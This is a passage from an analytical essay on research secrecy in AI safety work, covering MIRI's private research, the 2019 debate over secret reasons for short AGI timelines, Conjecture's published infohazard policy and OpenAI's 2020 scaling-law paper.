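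The team understood that members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas but could share their own as they saw fit. But the point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so it was hard to separate their ideas from his. Before telling an outsider anything, the members would have needed a long conversation about which insights had led to which others. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Kosoy's scales would not have helped, because they rate individual results, and a way of thinking may lead to many results or none.

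When a reader asked what evidence there was for so unusual a belief, Kwa answered with some rough numbers. There was perhaps a 15% chance that the mindset was useful. If it was, the chance that it would spread was about 15% if the team was careful and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. Kwa had once been more confident in some of the methods and would then have put the chance of usefulness at 45%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the mindset is both useful and spreads:

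| Chance that the mindset is useful | Team is careful | Team talks widely | Added by talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (Kwa's earlier view) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |
| 15% (Kwa's view in 2023) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |

The last column matters most for the decision to talk, because some risk remains even if the team is careful. If the team's success would do as much good as the mindset's spread would do harm, then on Kwa's earlier view, talking widely was worthwhile only if it raised the team's chance of success by about 16 percentage points, which is a lot for inexperienced researchers working on a difficult problem. On the later view, about 5 points would be enough. Kwa stressed that all the numbers were very rough and that people can hardly tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters. If the mindset had only a 1.5% chance of being useful, talking widely would add about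 half a point.

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious," had lacked sufficient evidence of danger, and should have shared more. A team that is stuck probably doesn't hold severe infohazards, and it has more to gain from advice. Late in the project, the team spoke to another alignment researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who told them that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to promise easy discoveries. Kwa would have left the project sooner if the team had heard this criticism earlier.

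Kwa also suggested that such a team could work in public until it began to produce impressive results and only then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. The team would then have received criticism when it most needed it. But outsiders could tell from the sudden silence that the work had begun to succeed, and they could use the earlier publications to work out where to look.

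Soares replied that the dialogue left out how the project had begun. Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had been happy to fund it but reluctant to give it much of his time. They had settled for occasional meetings, which in his view explained many of the apparent mistakes. He also said he thought some of his ideas might speed up AI capabilities, which was very different from being confident that any of them worked. He referred to *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (2023), a LessWrong post that proposes calling such ideas "infohazardous if true." Someone may reasonably withhold an idea that is probably wrong, so secrecy is poor evidence that they believe it.

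Soares also said that the team had misunderstood its own rules. He said his agreement about sharing information was with Hebbar, and the others owed confidentiality to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to him. He had tried to explain this to the whole team, perhaps without success. Kwa then corrected the earlier account, saying that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases but that the team had preferred to ask him because his models differed from theirs. At least some members may therefore have followed a stricter rule than the one Soares thought he had set.

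Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, did not share Kwa's view. He found the secrecy requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Gillen estimated that poor communication with Soares had roughly halved the speed of the work. Kwa attributed much of the failure to inexperience and a shortage of concrete problems. Secrecy delayed some useful criticism, but the team might well have failed even without secrecy.

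### What MIRI has said since

By then, MIRI was disappointed with its private research of 2017. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the research back and looking for more promising approaches.

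Outsiders could have helped find out which explanation was right only if they had seen the details. MIRI still had a reason to withhold them, because some of its staff were trying to rescue the project. Most of its other research was also private by default. It published some theoretical work, including Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, but warned that this was generally "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole, so readers couldn't use it to judge the private work.

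The fundraising difficulty Soares had predicted was not apparent in 2020. MIRI reported about $6.4 million in support that year and held no winter fundraiser. Its donors were evidently willing to trust it without seeing much of its work.

In 2024 MIRI said that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it saw some hope in an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also led some of its staff to think it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. By Soares's own 2018 argument, this weakens the case for secrecy, because a new theoretical foundation has little time to affect capabilities if existing methods are nearly enough.

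Money came up again at the end of 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. A reader of the appeal asked for a list of the institute's outputs and budgets, and said that withholding most of its work for fear of infohazards was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that this fear was why the institute had made its research private by default, but that it published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one. The employee thought that one large, speculative research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though it had led to essentially nothing.

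The reader had also suggested a compromise for projects too dangerous to describe. MIRI could report how many hours it had spent on them, what class of project they were and whether they were still active. For an abandoned project, the hours alone would reveal almost nothing about the ideas, but donors would learn from them how much of their money had gone into work they could not see.

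## The 2019 argument over secret reasons for expecting AGI soon

An organisation that expects AGI soon because of its private research cannot fully explain its forecast, so outsiders have to take it on trust, as MIRI's donors did with its research. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked such forecasts in July 2019 in *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an unnamed AI organisation that thought AGI would probably come within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret, saying that anyone who learned them could build AGI even sooner. When Taylor mentioned this to a colleague, he called it "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it. She thought a lie was the most likely explanation.

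One reader of *The AI Timelines Scam* guessed that the organisation was MIRI, which had made its research private by default in 2018. If so, the description is only roughly accurate, because Soares had written that same year that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines.

Taylor thought most of the people involved were engaged in motivated reasoning, hiding their motives even from themselves, rather than lying consciously. A commenter objected that "lie" and "scam" are the wrong words for an honest report of biased reasoning. Taylor replied that she didn't know how much Bernie Madoff had admitted to himself about what he was doing, but he had still run a pyramid scheme.

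### Why Taylor distrusted the forecast

Her main argument was that people who want funding have a motive to predict early success, because a project that may soon succeed is easier to fund than one that may succeed in a century. Henry Markram, the founder of the Human Brain Project, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

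Fear of a rival can also attract funding. Taylor compared talk of an AI race to the "missile gap," the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. In 1982 Japan began Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a large project meant to produce machine intelligence. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department started a long programme of its own. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to get government support.

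Both projects made their forecasts openly, so they are evidence that forecasters exaggerate, but not that secrecy hides exaggeration. Still, secrecy would have made the exaggeration harder to detect. Critics dismissed the Human Brain Project as a failure six years before its deadline, and they would have had much less evidence if Markram had kept his plan secret.

Several commenters thought Taylor's account of the incentives was one-sided. One pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, which don't sell AI. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities have a motive too, because a very risky technology creates demand for experts on its risks. Others described pressure in the opposite direction. Many AI researchers remembered earlier periods when inflated hopes collapsed and funding dried up, so they regarded long timelines as the respectable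 view. Taylor's essay gives good reason to discount an unexplained forecast of early AGI, but she did not estimate how strong these pressures were compared with the ones she described, so readers can't tell from it how large the discount should be.

### Two technologies that fit together

Vaniver, a LessWrong administrator and MIRI employee giving a personal view, explained how an honest person could make the claim that Taylor distrusted. Someone might expect AGI soon because technologies X and Y fit together neatly, and saying so in public would invite a reader to combine them. But the combination might fail, and somebody else may already know that it does. Vaniver thought private discussion was much better than none for finding this out, and not obviously worse than public discussion.

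This kind of discretion also skews the public debate. Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. A commenter saw a pattern in this. Suppose Alice fears that terrorists will turn to biological weapons, and someone publishes an essay arguing that such weapons are hard to use. Alice cannot refute it by listing the steps that would work. If researchers who expect AGI soon behave like Alice, readers will mostly see arguments that it is far away, so a shortage of good published arguments for short timelines is only weak evidence against short timelines.

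Taylor accepted that some technical details of dangerous technology should stay secret. But she thought it unwise to keep strategy secret, because people do less harm when they understand the situation and are less likely to start an arms race when they know one another's plans. A commenter answered that people can infer details from strategy. For example, a group that puts special effort into biosecurity reveals how dangerous it thinks biology is compared with other sciences.

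The commenter's historical example was the Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle would save money, which was obviously untrue. The Soviet Union assumed that a rational government must have a secret use for it, and built a copy to be ready when it learned what that use was. No such use existed, but the commenter thought that if one had, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

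The part about Soviet suspicion is largely true. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* quotes Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute. The Americans had been launching less than 150 tons a year, and with the shuttle they planned to launch 1,770 tons and bring 820 tons back. They promised to cut costs tenfold, but Mozzhorin's institute calculated that the shuttle would save nothing and concluded that it had a military purpose. His researchers guessed that it would carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit and return them to Earth for modification.

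Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, of the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, also refused to believe in the savings, but in 1976 they concluded that the shuttle could dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and climb out again. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, they relied on a faulty translation that made the Defense Department the shuttle's main user instead of an important one, and they overlooked that its cargo bay doors were on top and could not open during re-entry. Sikharulidze specialized in re-entry, which may be why he looked there for the shuttle's secret purpose.

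The Soviet leadership approved Buran, the Soviet shuttle, by decree on 17 February 1976, nine days before the first printing of the bombing study. The study therefore cannot have led to the decision, although several veterans of the programme credited it. The decree did give mostly military aims, and it called for a payload close to the American shuttle's. Buran made one short uncrewed flight, in 1988.

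The case supports only part of the commenter's claim. An explanation that doesn't add up can make rivals look for a hidden one, but two groups of capable researchers who started from the same puzzle guessed different secrets, and both were wrong. Since there was no secret to find, the case cannot show whether they would have found a real one. It also suggests that unexplained forecasts are dangerous in another way, because a rival that hears "AGI soon, for reasons we cannot share" may start an expensive programme of its own, even if the reasons are bad.

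### Publishing the forecast without the reasons

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed a compromise. He agreed that announcing that X and Y fit together could be harmful, but suggested that an organisation could still publish its probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, along with the share of its reasoning that rests on technical views it won't disclose. It could explain the rest of its reasoning, which would draw on base rates and other general considerations.

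Suppose an organisation puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 60%. It says it gave 30% of the weight to base rates, which alone suggest a 20% chance, and 70% to private technical reasons. If the forecast is a weighted average, the private reasons alone must suggest about 77%. A listener who distrusts the private reasons can set them aside and keep the 20%. Without the split, the listener would not know how much of the forecast outsiders could check.

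A single split of this kind reveals almost nothing about X and Y, though a series may reveal more. If the forecast and the private share both jump the month after somebody publishes a paper on memory in neural networks, readers will look closely at that paper.

Ngo listed four costs of keeping quiet about timelines:

- Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about timelines, and then they do less relevant research. Ngo was sceptical of any reasoning that nobody had written down and exposed to public criticism.
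- People waste effort working out one another's arguments from scratch and deciding whom to trust.
- It becomes harder to build common knowledge, which people need in order to coordinate.
- The field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

He added that the likelier the reasoning is to be wrong, the less harm it does to publish it. Predicting the future is very hard, and he saw no sign that safety researchers were better at it than thoughtful people elsewhere in machine learning. Vaniver mostly agreed. But an organisation that bases a confident forecast on a secret idea presumably thinks the idea is right, and so considers it dangerous to publish. A listener who thinks the idea is probably wrong would want it published, but has no way to examine it while it stays secret.

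### What a listener should believe

The more likely a speaker is to be biased, the less an unexplained forecast should move a listener. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within 20 years, and an organisation then announces that AGI will probably arrive in that time but that its reasons are secret. If the organisation is unbiased, its research would lead it to announce this 80% of the time when AGI is that close and 20% of the time when it isn't. If it is biased, it would announce this either way.

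Say that Bob gives even odds on bias. The chance of the announcement is then 90% if AGI is close and 60% if it is not. The announcement multiplies Bob's odds by 90/60, or 1.5, from 3 to 7 to 4.5 to 7, which is a probability of 39%. The same calculation gives these results for other degrees of suspicion:

| Chance that the organisation is biased, before it speaks | Factor by which Bob's odds rise | Bob's new estimate |
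|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 63% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 31% |

If Bob began with even odds that the organisation was biased, he should also raise that chance to 72%, because a biased organisation always makes this announcement and a sound one often doesn't. His opinion of the organisation therefore changes more than his opinion about AGI, which is a milder version of the colleague's reaction in Taylor's essay. He still shouldn't ignore the forecast, because it raises his estimate for AGI by nine percentage points.

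If the organisation had said AGI was probably further off, Bob could have ruled out this kind of bias, and his estimate would have fallen to 10%. The numbers are invented, and they leave out any bias towards long timelines, which some of Taylor's critics thought was more common.

Bob should also be careful not to treat an organisation's hurry as a forecast that AGI will come soon, since the organisation may only be guarding against a small risk. Vaniver noted that people often prepare for an early date without thinking it the most likely one, much as someone with a 5% chance of Lyme disease might sensibly see a doctor.

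### Secret reasons for secrecy

Bob would trust the organisation more if it explained why its reasons were dangerous to share, but that explanation might be dangerous too. Vaniver imagined having five reasons for wanting some discussions to be private, only three of which were easy to state. Listeners who heard those three might think they were the only reasons, so it could be less misleading to say only that the factors together favoured privacy.

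Ngo asked why anyone would want discussions about privacy to be private. Vaniver gave the example of a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and hides some opinions that might count against her. She can't safely announce that she is hiding her views on a particular subject, because that would show she has something to hide. In the same way, anyone who says that a certain combination of technologies is too dangerous to discuss reveals which combination to try.

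This kind of secrecy has no obvious stopping point. An organisation may keep secret its reasons for its forecast, its reasons for thinking those reasons dangerous, and its reasons for not explaining the danger. Outsiders have less to examine at each step, until they have only the organisation's word.

Taylor would not go past the first step. If somebody tells her that a topic is dangerous and that even the abstract argument for its danger is too dangerous to state, she won't believe them. She called that claim "frankly absurd." People can make abstract arguments without revealing technical details, for instance by discussing historical cases or hypothetical situations. Vaniver had just done so by saying that an unnamed X might fit an unnamed Y, which nobody could use to build anything.

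Such an argument shows that dangerous reasons can exist, but not that a given organisation has any. Taylor suggested using a trusted intermediary to check this. Alice shows her secret reasons to Carol, whom both she and Bob trust, and Carol tells Bob how dangerous they are. Carol could also tell him whether the reasons support the forecast.

Suppose Carol endorses a sound organisation's reasons 90% of the time and a biased one's 20% of the time. Bob's estimate, which was 39% after the announcement, rises to 51% if she endorses the reasons and falls to about 32% if she doesn't. If Carol belongs to the organisation's social circle and would endorse a biased organisation's reasons 60% of the time, her endorsement raises Bob's estimate only to 42%.

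A commenter doubted that generally trusted arbiters exist, because people often trust someone like Carol for private reasons, perhaps having once talked to her and found her sensible. Taylor conceded that nobody is trusted by everyone, but said that two particular people can often find a third whom they both trust. This works for two researchers, but an organisation that wants to convince a whole field may need many arbiters, and it has to show each of them the secret.

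Another commenter defended Alice, arguing that if she is honest and right, Taylor's policy makes her either reveal something dangerous or lose a reputation she deserves. AI safety had so few researchers at the time that punishing the best-informed ones would harm the field. The commenter also feared that Alice would avoid research she might later have to justify, a worry similar to the one behind MIRI's privacy policy. Taylor replied that if Alice would neither argue in the abstract nor confide in a Carol, there was only a small chance that she was right, and she would lose reputation for that reason. Taylor thought the most likely explanation was the habits of a clique rather than simple selfishness.

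Taylor has the stronger argument overall. Bob's doubts are unfair to Alice if she is honest, but he cannot tell whether she is, and she can do more than he can to fix that. Alice's defence is strongest when she has tried and failed to find an intermediary.

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed a similar regress in government. Democracies need some secrets, because certain policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew about them, but citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. Thompson argued that a government may keep a secret only if it justifies that decision in a process that is not itself secret. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) describes his condition as "second order publicity about first order secrecy." The regress therefore ends at the second step, about where Taylor ended it.

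Immanuel Kant had proposed a weaker test: whether the principle behind an action could survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test is hypothetical and may leave room for actual secrecy. Alice could pass it in her own mind without telling anyone, whereas Thompson's condition requires her to make her case to other people.

The British government once gave its reasons for secrecy in roughly the way Thompson had in mind. It refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq (Leiden University, 2026). The Attorney General explained in a formal statement that ministers must be able to challenge one another in private. Anyone could dispute this reason without having seen the minutes.

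But they could not tell whether the minutes contained the frank argument the government said it was protecting. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* similarly argues that elections are an effective means of oversight only if citizens have a right to the information they need. Thompson's condition lets outsiders judge a secrecy rule but not how well officials apply it, so it works best alongside someone like Carol.

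A research institute is also unelected, unlike a government. Its donors can stop giving, and other researchers can decline to rely on its forecasts, but neither group can force it to explain itself. Thompson's condition is therefore voluntary for an institute. An institute could meet it by publishing its procedure for deciding what to withhold and a general account of the danger, while keeping its list of ingredients private.

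### The forecast in late 2026

The 20 years in Taylor's essay run until 2039, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but it looks much better than it did in 2019. One of the original commenters returned to the discussion six years later and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, people who promoted AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it. The commenter still thought that "AGI" might have been the wrong word and that some promoters had argued badly.

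Timelines have become much shorter since then. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and her published estimate was influential at the funder Open Philanthropy. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes timelines like hers as a serious mistake. A participant in the discussion replied that Cotra's timelines had not obviously aged worse than Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Such disputes are hard to settle when one side gave fewer dates. A former MIRI employee, recalling another old disagreement about how fast AI would advance, wished everybody had been clearer at the time about what they were predicting.

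Unexplained forecasts have also continued. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would learn as people do and become superhuman in "five to twenty" years. When Patel asked how to build such systems, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely. Davies (2025), in *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, presumed that the motive was commercial and asked what the public should make of such a claim. Bob can treat the forecast like the announcement from Taylor's organisation, bearing in mind that a company has an interest in hiding its methods and sounding optimistic.

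A commenter on Davies's post thought forecasts like Sutskever's deserved little weight. One of the commenter's examples was a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code by late 2025. The actual share at that time was lower, even at Anthropic. People could check this prediction because he gave a number and a date.

AGI arriving before 2039 would not show that the secret reasons were good. In the example, Bob initially gave a 50% chance that the organisation was biased, then raised it to 72% after its announcement. If AGI does arrive before 2039, he should lower it only to 56%, still above his starting point. This is because a biased organisation always predicts early AGI, so its prediction will be correct whenever AGI comes early.

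A sound organisation can also be right for the wrong reason. It may have expected AGI because X and Y fit together, whereas AGI arrives because companies train ever larger language models. Outsiders can judge the organisation's reasons only if they can eventually read them. The organisation could leave a dated, sealed statement with an intermediary, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the statement, which reveals nothing about the text but lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered it. Once somebody else has combined X and Y in public, the organisation can release the statement without revealing anything dangerous.

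## Conjecture's published secrecy policy

In July 2022 Conjecture, a London alignment company founded that year by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, published its internal rules for keeping research secret. Publishing them met much of Thompson's condition, because anyone could read and dispute the rules without seeing the research. According to EA Forum's *Conjecture* page, the company's founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who built large language models and released them openly. Leahy said that EleutherAI had had trouble with infohazards because it worked so much in public. He wanted a policy that would give people time to think, so that they shared information deliberately.

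Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) begins with three reasons for publishing it. The company wanted outsiders to hold it to account ("shame on us if we break this principle"). It hoped that researchers at different organisations would talk more freely if they all followed similar rules. It wanted readers to suggest something better. Kosoy, Yudkowsky and Christiano were among the draft's reviewers, who did not agree on everything. The policy covers only information that could advance AGI capabilities, not information that would merely embarrass the company.

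### Three levels and a coordinator

When a project starts, its leader meets the company's "infohazard coordinator." They discuss what the project covers, where the information already exists, who knows about it and who should. Then they choose one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
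| Private | Certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | Every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of outside advisers |
| Public | Anyone | |

Each secret or private project has an access document, which records who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. Where possible, Conjecture applied the levels to whole projects or code repositories, because a few large secrets are easier to keep track of than many small ones. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary.

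Leahy was the coordinator and had access to everything. Other employees could say that they worked on a secret project, but nothing more. If someone asked them directly, they were to admit that they were following an infohazard policy and explain why, although advice attached to the policy suggested talking about other work and avoiding the subject if they could. Conjecture would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked a secret on purpose, but promised to be lenient about mistakes. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would.

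Under these rules, it is much easier to make a project secret than to open it up again. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. A single member can then veto relaxing the secrecy, and Bostrom and colleagues showed that vetoes of this kind lead a group to suppress too much. Suppose a secret is harmless, but each person who knows it has an independent 10% chance of thinking it dangerous. Five members and the coordinator will all agree to relax the secrecy 53% of the time. Ten members and the coordinator will all agree only 31% of the time.

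One reader of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* called this effect a minor bug. A second reader, from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opposed decision by consensus in any organisation that has to move fast and wanted one person to be responsible for each decision. The second reader also warned that a busy coordinator could delay a project by months, and suggested deadlines, such as two days to answer a request to add a collaborator to a secret project.

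The outside advisers could have acted as trusted intermediaries. Conjecture was considering people such as Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but none had yet confirmed. Beren, a former Conjecture employee (Beren, 2026, *Intellectual Progress in 2025*), argued in an earlier essay on infohazards in alignment research generally that requests for rulings would overload a small group of trusted insiders, and that most of the insights a field needs come from people outside any such group.

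Project members had to consult the advisers only before making something public. The advisers could therefore stop a premature release, but they might never hear of a project that had stayed secret for no good reason.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture used a calculation to justify keeping secrets from its own staff. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is *p*^*n*. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the figures for five come from the same formula.

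| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

For 30 people to have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, each would have to be 99.65% reliable. Conjecture concluded that a secret would leak if everyone in the company knew it.

Dividing people into small groups limits the damage from leaks more than it prevents them. Suppose the 30 employees work on six secret projects, five to a project, and each is 95% reliable. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 79%. But each secret has only a 23% chance of getting out, so on average 1.4 of the six leak. If all 30 people knew all six secrets, and anyone who leaked revealed everything, the average would be 4.7.

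People also differ in how reliably they keep secrets, and secrecy itself can affect their reliability. Conjecture expected employees to be more likely to leak if their main projects were all secret or their trusted friends were outside the group. It considered adding someone to a secret project purely for emotional support. That person would know the general idea but none of the technical details.

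Unlike the small groups, Leahy, the coordinator, knows every secret, so one slip by him could reveal everything. The reader from Lightcone still wanted a second person to know all the secrets, because otherwise Leahy would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with. If each of the two is 95% reliable, the chance that at least one of them slips is about 10% instead of 5%. The added risk may be reasonable, because a second person could also tell Leahy when he is wrong.

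### Five examples of an infohazard

The policy's closest approach to criteria is a list of five things that employees should presume to be hazardous if they get out:

1. code that trains neural networks faster;
2. a new technique for doing so;
3. a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a technique from the published literature to train networks faster;
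5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using such a technique.

Conjecture calls the first three obvious. The other two protect no new technical knowledge, because the technique is already published. Conjecture included them because they draw attention to harmful ideas, which makes them what Bostrom calls attention hazards.

Knowing which techniques interest a company can help a rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers have published 1,000 techniques for faster training, and 20 of them work on large networks. A rival who picks one at random has a 2% chance of finding one that works. Conjecture's engineers pick out 50 that look promising, including 10 of the 20 that work. If the rival learns which 50 they picked, its chance rises to 20%. The engineers then test all 50 and keep using 10, of which 8 work. If the rival learns which techniques the company uses,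 which is the information the fourth item covers, its chance with each rises to 80%.

The fifth item matters only if Conjecture is good at judging what AI research needs. If the engineers choose no better than chance, others learn nothing useful from their interest.

The same reasoning makes criteria hard to publish. A list of ingredients reveals its owner's interests, and if revealing an interest in one published technique is hazardous, revealing a ranked list of research problems is probably worse. The five examples avoid this problem because they all concern faster training, which everyone in the field already wanted.

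But they also leave a lot out. In the invented institute, the researcher who cut the cost of training to a third would know at once that her method was a presumptive infohazard, but her colleague's immunology method, which lets a network learn new facts without losing old ones, is unlike any of the five.

### The missing criteria

The colleague would have to rely on a general rule that any new project should start as secret if it could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities. This could cover almost all alignment research. An example attached to the policy is more permissive. In it, Conjecture suggested that an employee who thinks some experiments have a very small chance of improving capabilities may discuss the idea without treating it as secret if it also helps alignment. Conjecture gave no figure for "very small," and it advised anyone in doubt to ask the project leader or the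 coordinator.

In a note beside the rules for new projects, Conjecture promised to "write better guidelines for deciding what status to assign projects" after some months of trial. Until then, the project leader and the coordinator decided each project's status. Their only written tests were the five examples and the general rule; they had no checklist like Kosoy's scales.

Roman Leventov complained on LessWrong that Conjecture had published "more of a process document." He wanted a policy that would tell him whether to treat a given idea as an infohazard and why. He inferred that the project leaders and the coordinator made the decisions by judgement, though he suggested that there might instead be written criteria that were private or secret.

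The promise of better guidelines suggests that in July 2022 his first explanation was right, at least about written criteria. But Conjecture also wanted its coordinator to have a map of what the company was working on and what it was deliberately not working on. Such a map is close to a model of AI research, and it may have existed only in Leahy's head, since under the policy employees were to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible.

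Readers could still examine the procedure, and they quickly found faults in it, including the vetoes and the burden on the coordinator, but they could not examine Conjecture's judgement of danger in the same way. If two companies adopted this policy word for word, but one believed that the main obstacle to AGI was the cost of training and the other believed it was learning after training, they might treat the same result in opposite ways. Outsiders could not learn this from the policies, which would be identical.

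The quarterly reviews were unlikely to correct such a judgement either. Employees would discuss the policy, focusing on clarifying unclear or contradictory rules and adding new ones that promote safety. But an employee who knew about only one secret project couldn't tell whether the company was classifying its projects sensibly. In a discussion of Beren's essay, a commenter pointed out that someone can be very bad at recognising infohazards for a long time without noticing, because they get so little feedback.

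*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that people keep quiet about anything a colleague tells them in the belief that it is dangerous, even if they think the colleague is wrong. They are free to talk if they already knew it or later discover it themselves. Two organisations could cooperate under this rule without explaining their criteria to each other. However, the more cautious one would decide what both could say about its ideas, and neither could publish an argument that a particular secret is harmless. Conjecture's own policy has both organisations in a joint project choose an adjudicator they trust to settle disagreements.

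### After publication

The policy had little visible influence on other organisations. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that the policy bound all employees and that many people had praised it. No other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. The retrospective does not cover how many projects were secret, whether anything had leaked, or how often the coordinator had refused a request. One reader had asked for a follow-up after six months, but recognised that Conjecture might struggle to provide one without leaking information.

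Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), an edited version on the company's website that still bears the original month, contains the same five examples and no new criteria. It no longer includes the promise of better guidelines or the names of possible outside advisers, although a later passage still refers readers to the list of "Trusted Sources" above. The company may have written the guidelines and kept them internal, given up on them, or simply removed a mention of unfinished work from a public page, so the edit did not make Leventov's question easier to answer.

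In 2023 critics of Conjecture described the policy as a fairly standard way of dividing up research, similar to those used in hedge funds and classified projects. They worried that it concentrated power in Leahy, who was both chief executive and coordinator. Employees who didn't know about much of the company's work could not judge whether it was adding to the risk from AI. As far as the critics knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could also overturn the policy, which would weaken the accountability Conjecture had hoped for.

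The critics also found it hard to assess Conjecture's new research programme, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in humanlike ways, because the company withheld details as infohazards. They suggested showing the details to a few trusted outside researchers. Conjecture called the critique as a whole a "hit piece" and said it contained inaccuracies.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The policy names successors to the coordinator, but has no rule for what happens to the secrets if the company closes. Other researchers have probably published some of these secrets independently by now. A list of those would let outsiders see for the first time what Conjecture had considered dangerous and whether it had been right, but the policy makes nobody responsible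 for writing one.

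## Scaling laws: a model of AI progress that was published

Outsiders can't check whether Conjecture's secrets were dangerous, but they can see what people do after an organisation publishes a model of AI research. OpenAI published such a model in January 2020. Some researchers have since argued that OpenAI's papers from that year sped up the development of advanced AI.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how the performance of language models changes with scale. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training texts contained from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

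They scored each model by its test loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss fell along a power law,

*L* = (*k* / *X*)^*a*,

where *X* is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power ("compute"), and *k* and *a* are constants that differ between the three. Each version holds when nothing else is in short supply.

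| What increases | Exponent *a* | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 41% |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 48% |
| Compute, split in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 29% |

For example, the formula gives a loss of 2.49 for a training budget of 3.64 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. With a thousand times the compute, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the loss is 1.76, or 29% lower. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 8% to 17%.

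These returns diminish quickly, but a laboratory could estimate them before spending the money. It could also work out that it mainly needed to buy chips. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. A laboratory didn't need much more text either, because the best use of a thousandfold increase in compute was a model about 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times as much data.

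This is a model of AI research in which scale is the main factor, but it covers only text prediction. Kaplan and colleagues did not know whether a lower loss would make systems better at useful tasks, and they warned that smooth curves might hide abrupt changes in ability. They also calculated that their laws would contradict one another at roughly 10^12 parameters, so the laws had to fail by that point.

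### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-3 when it published the law. Ben Cottier's series for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that training ended in about October 2019. The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. Cottier thought that testing the model and writing the paper took about three months, which leaves about four months of delay.

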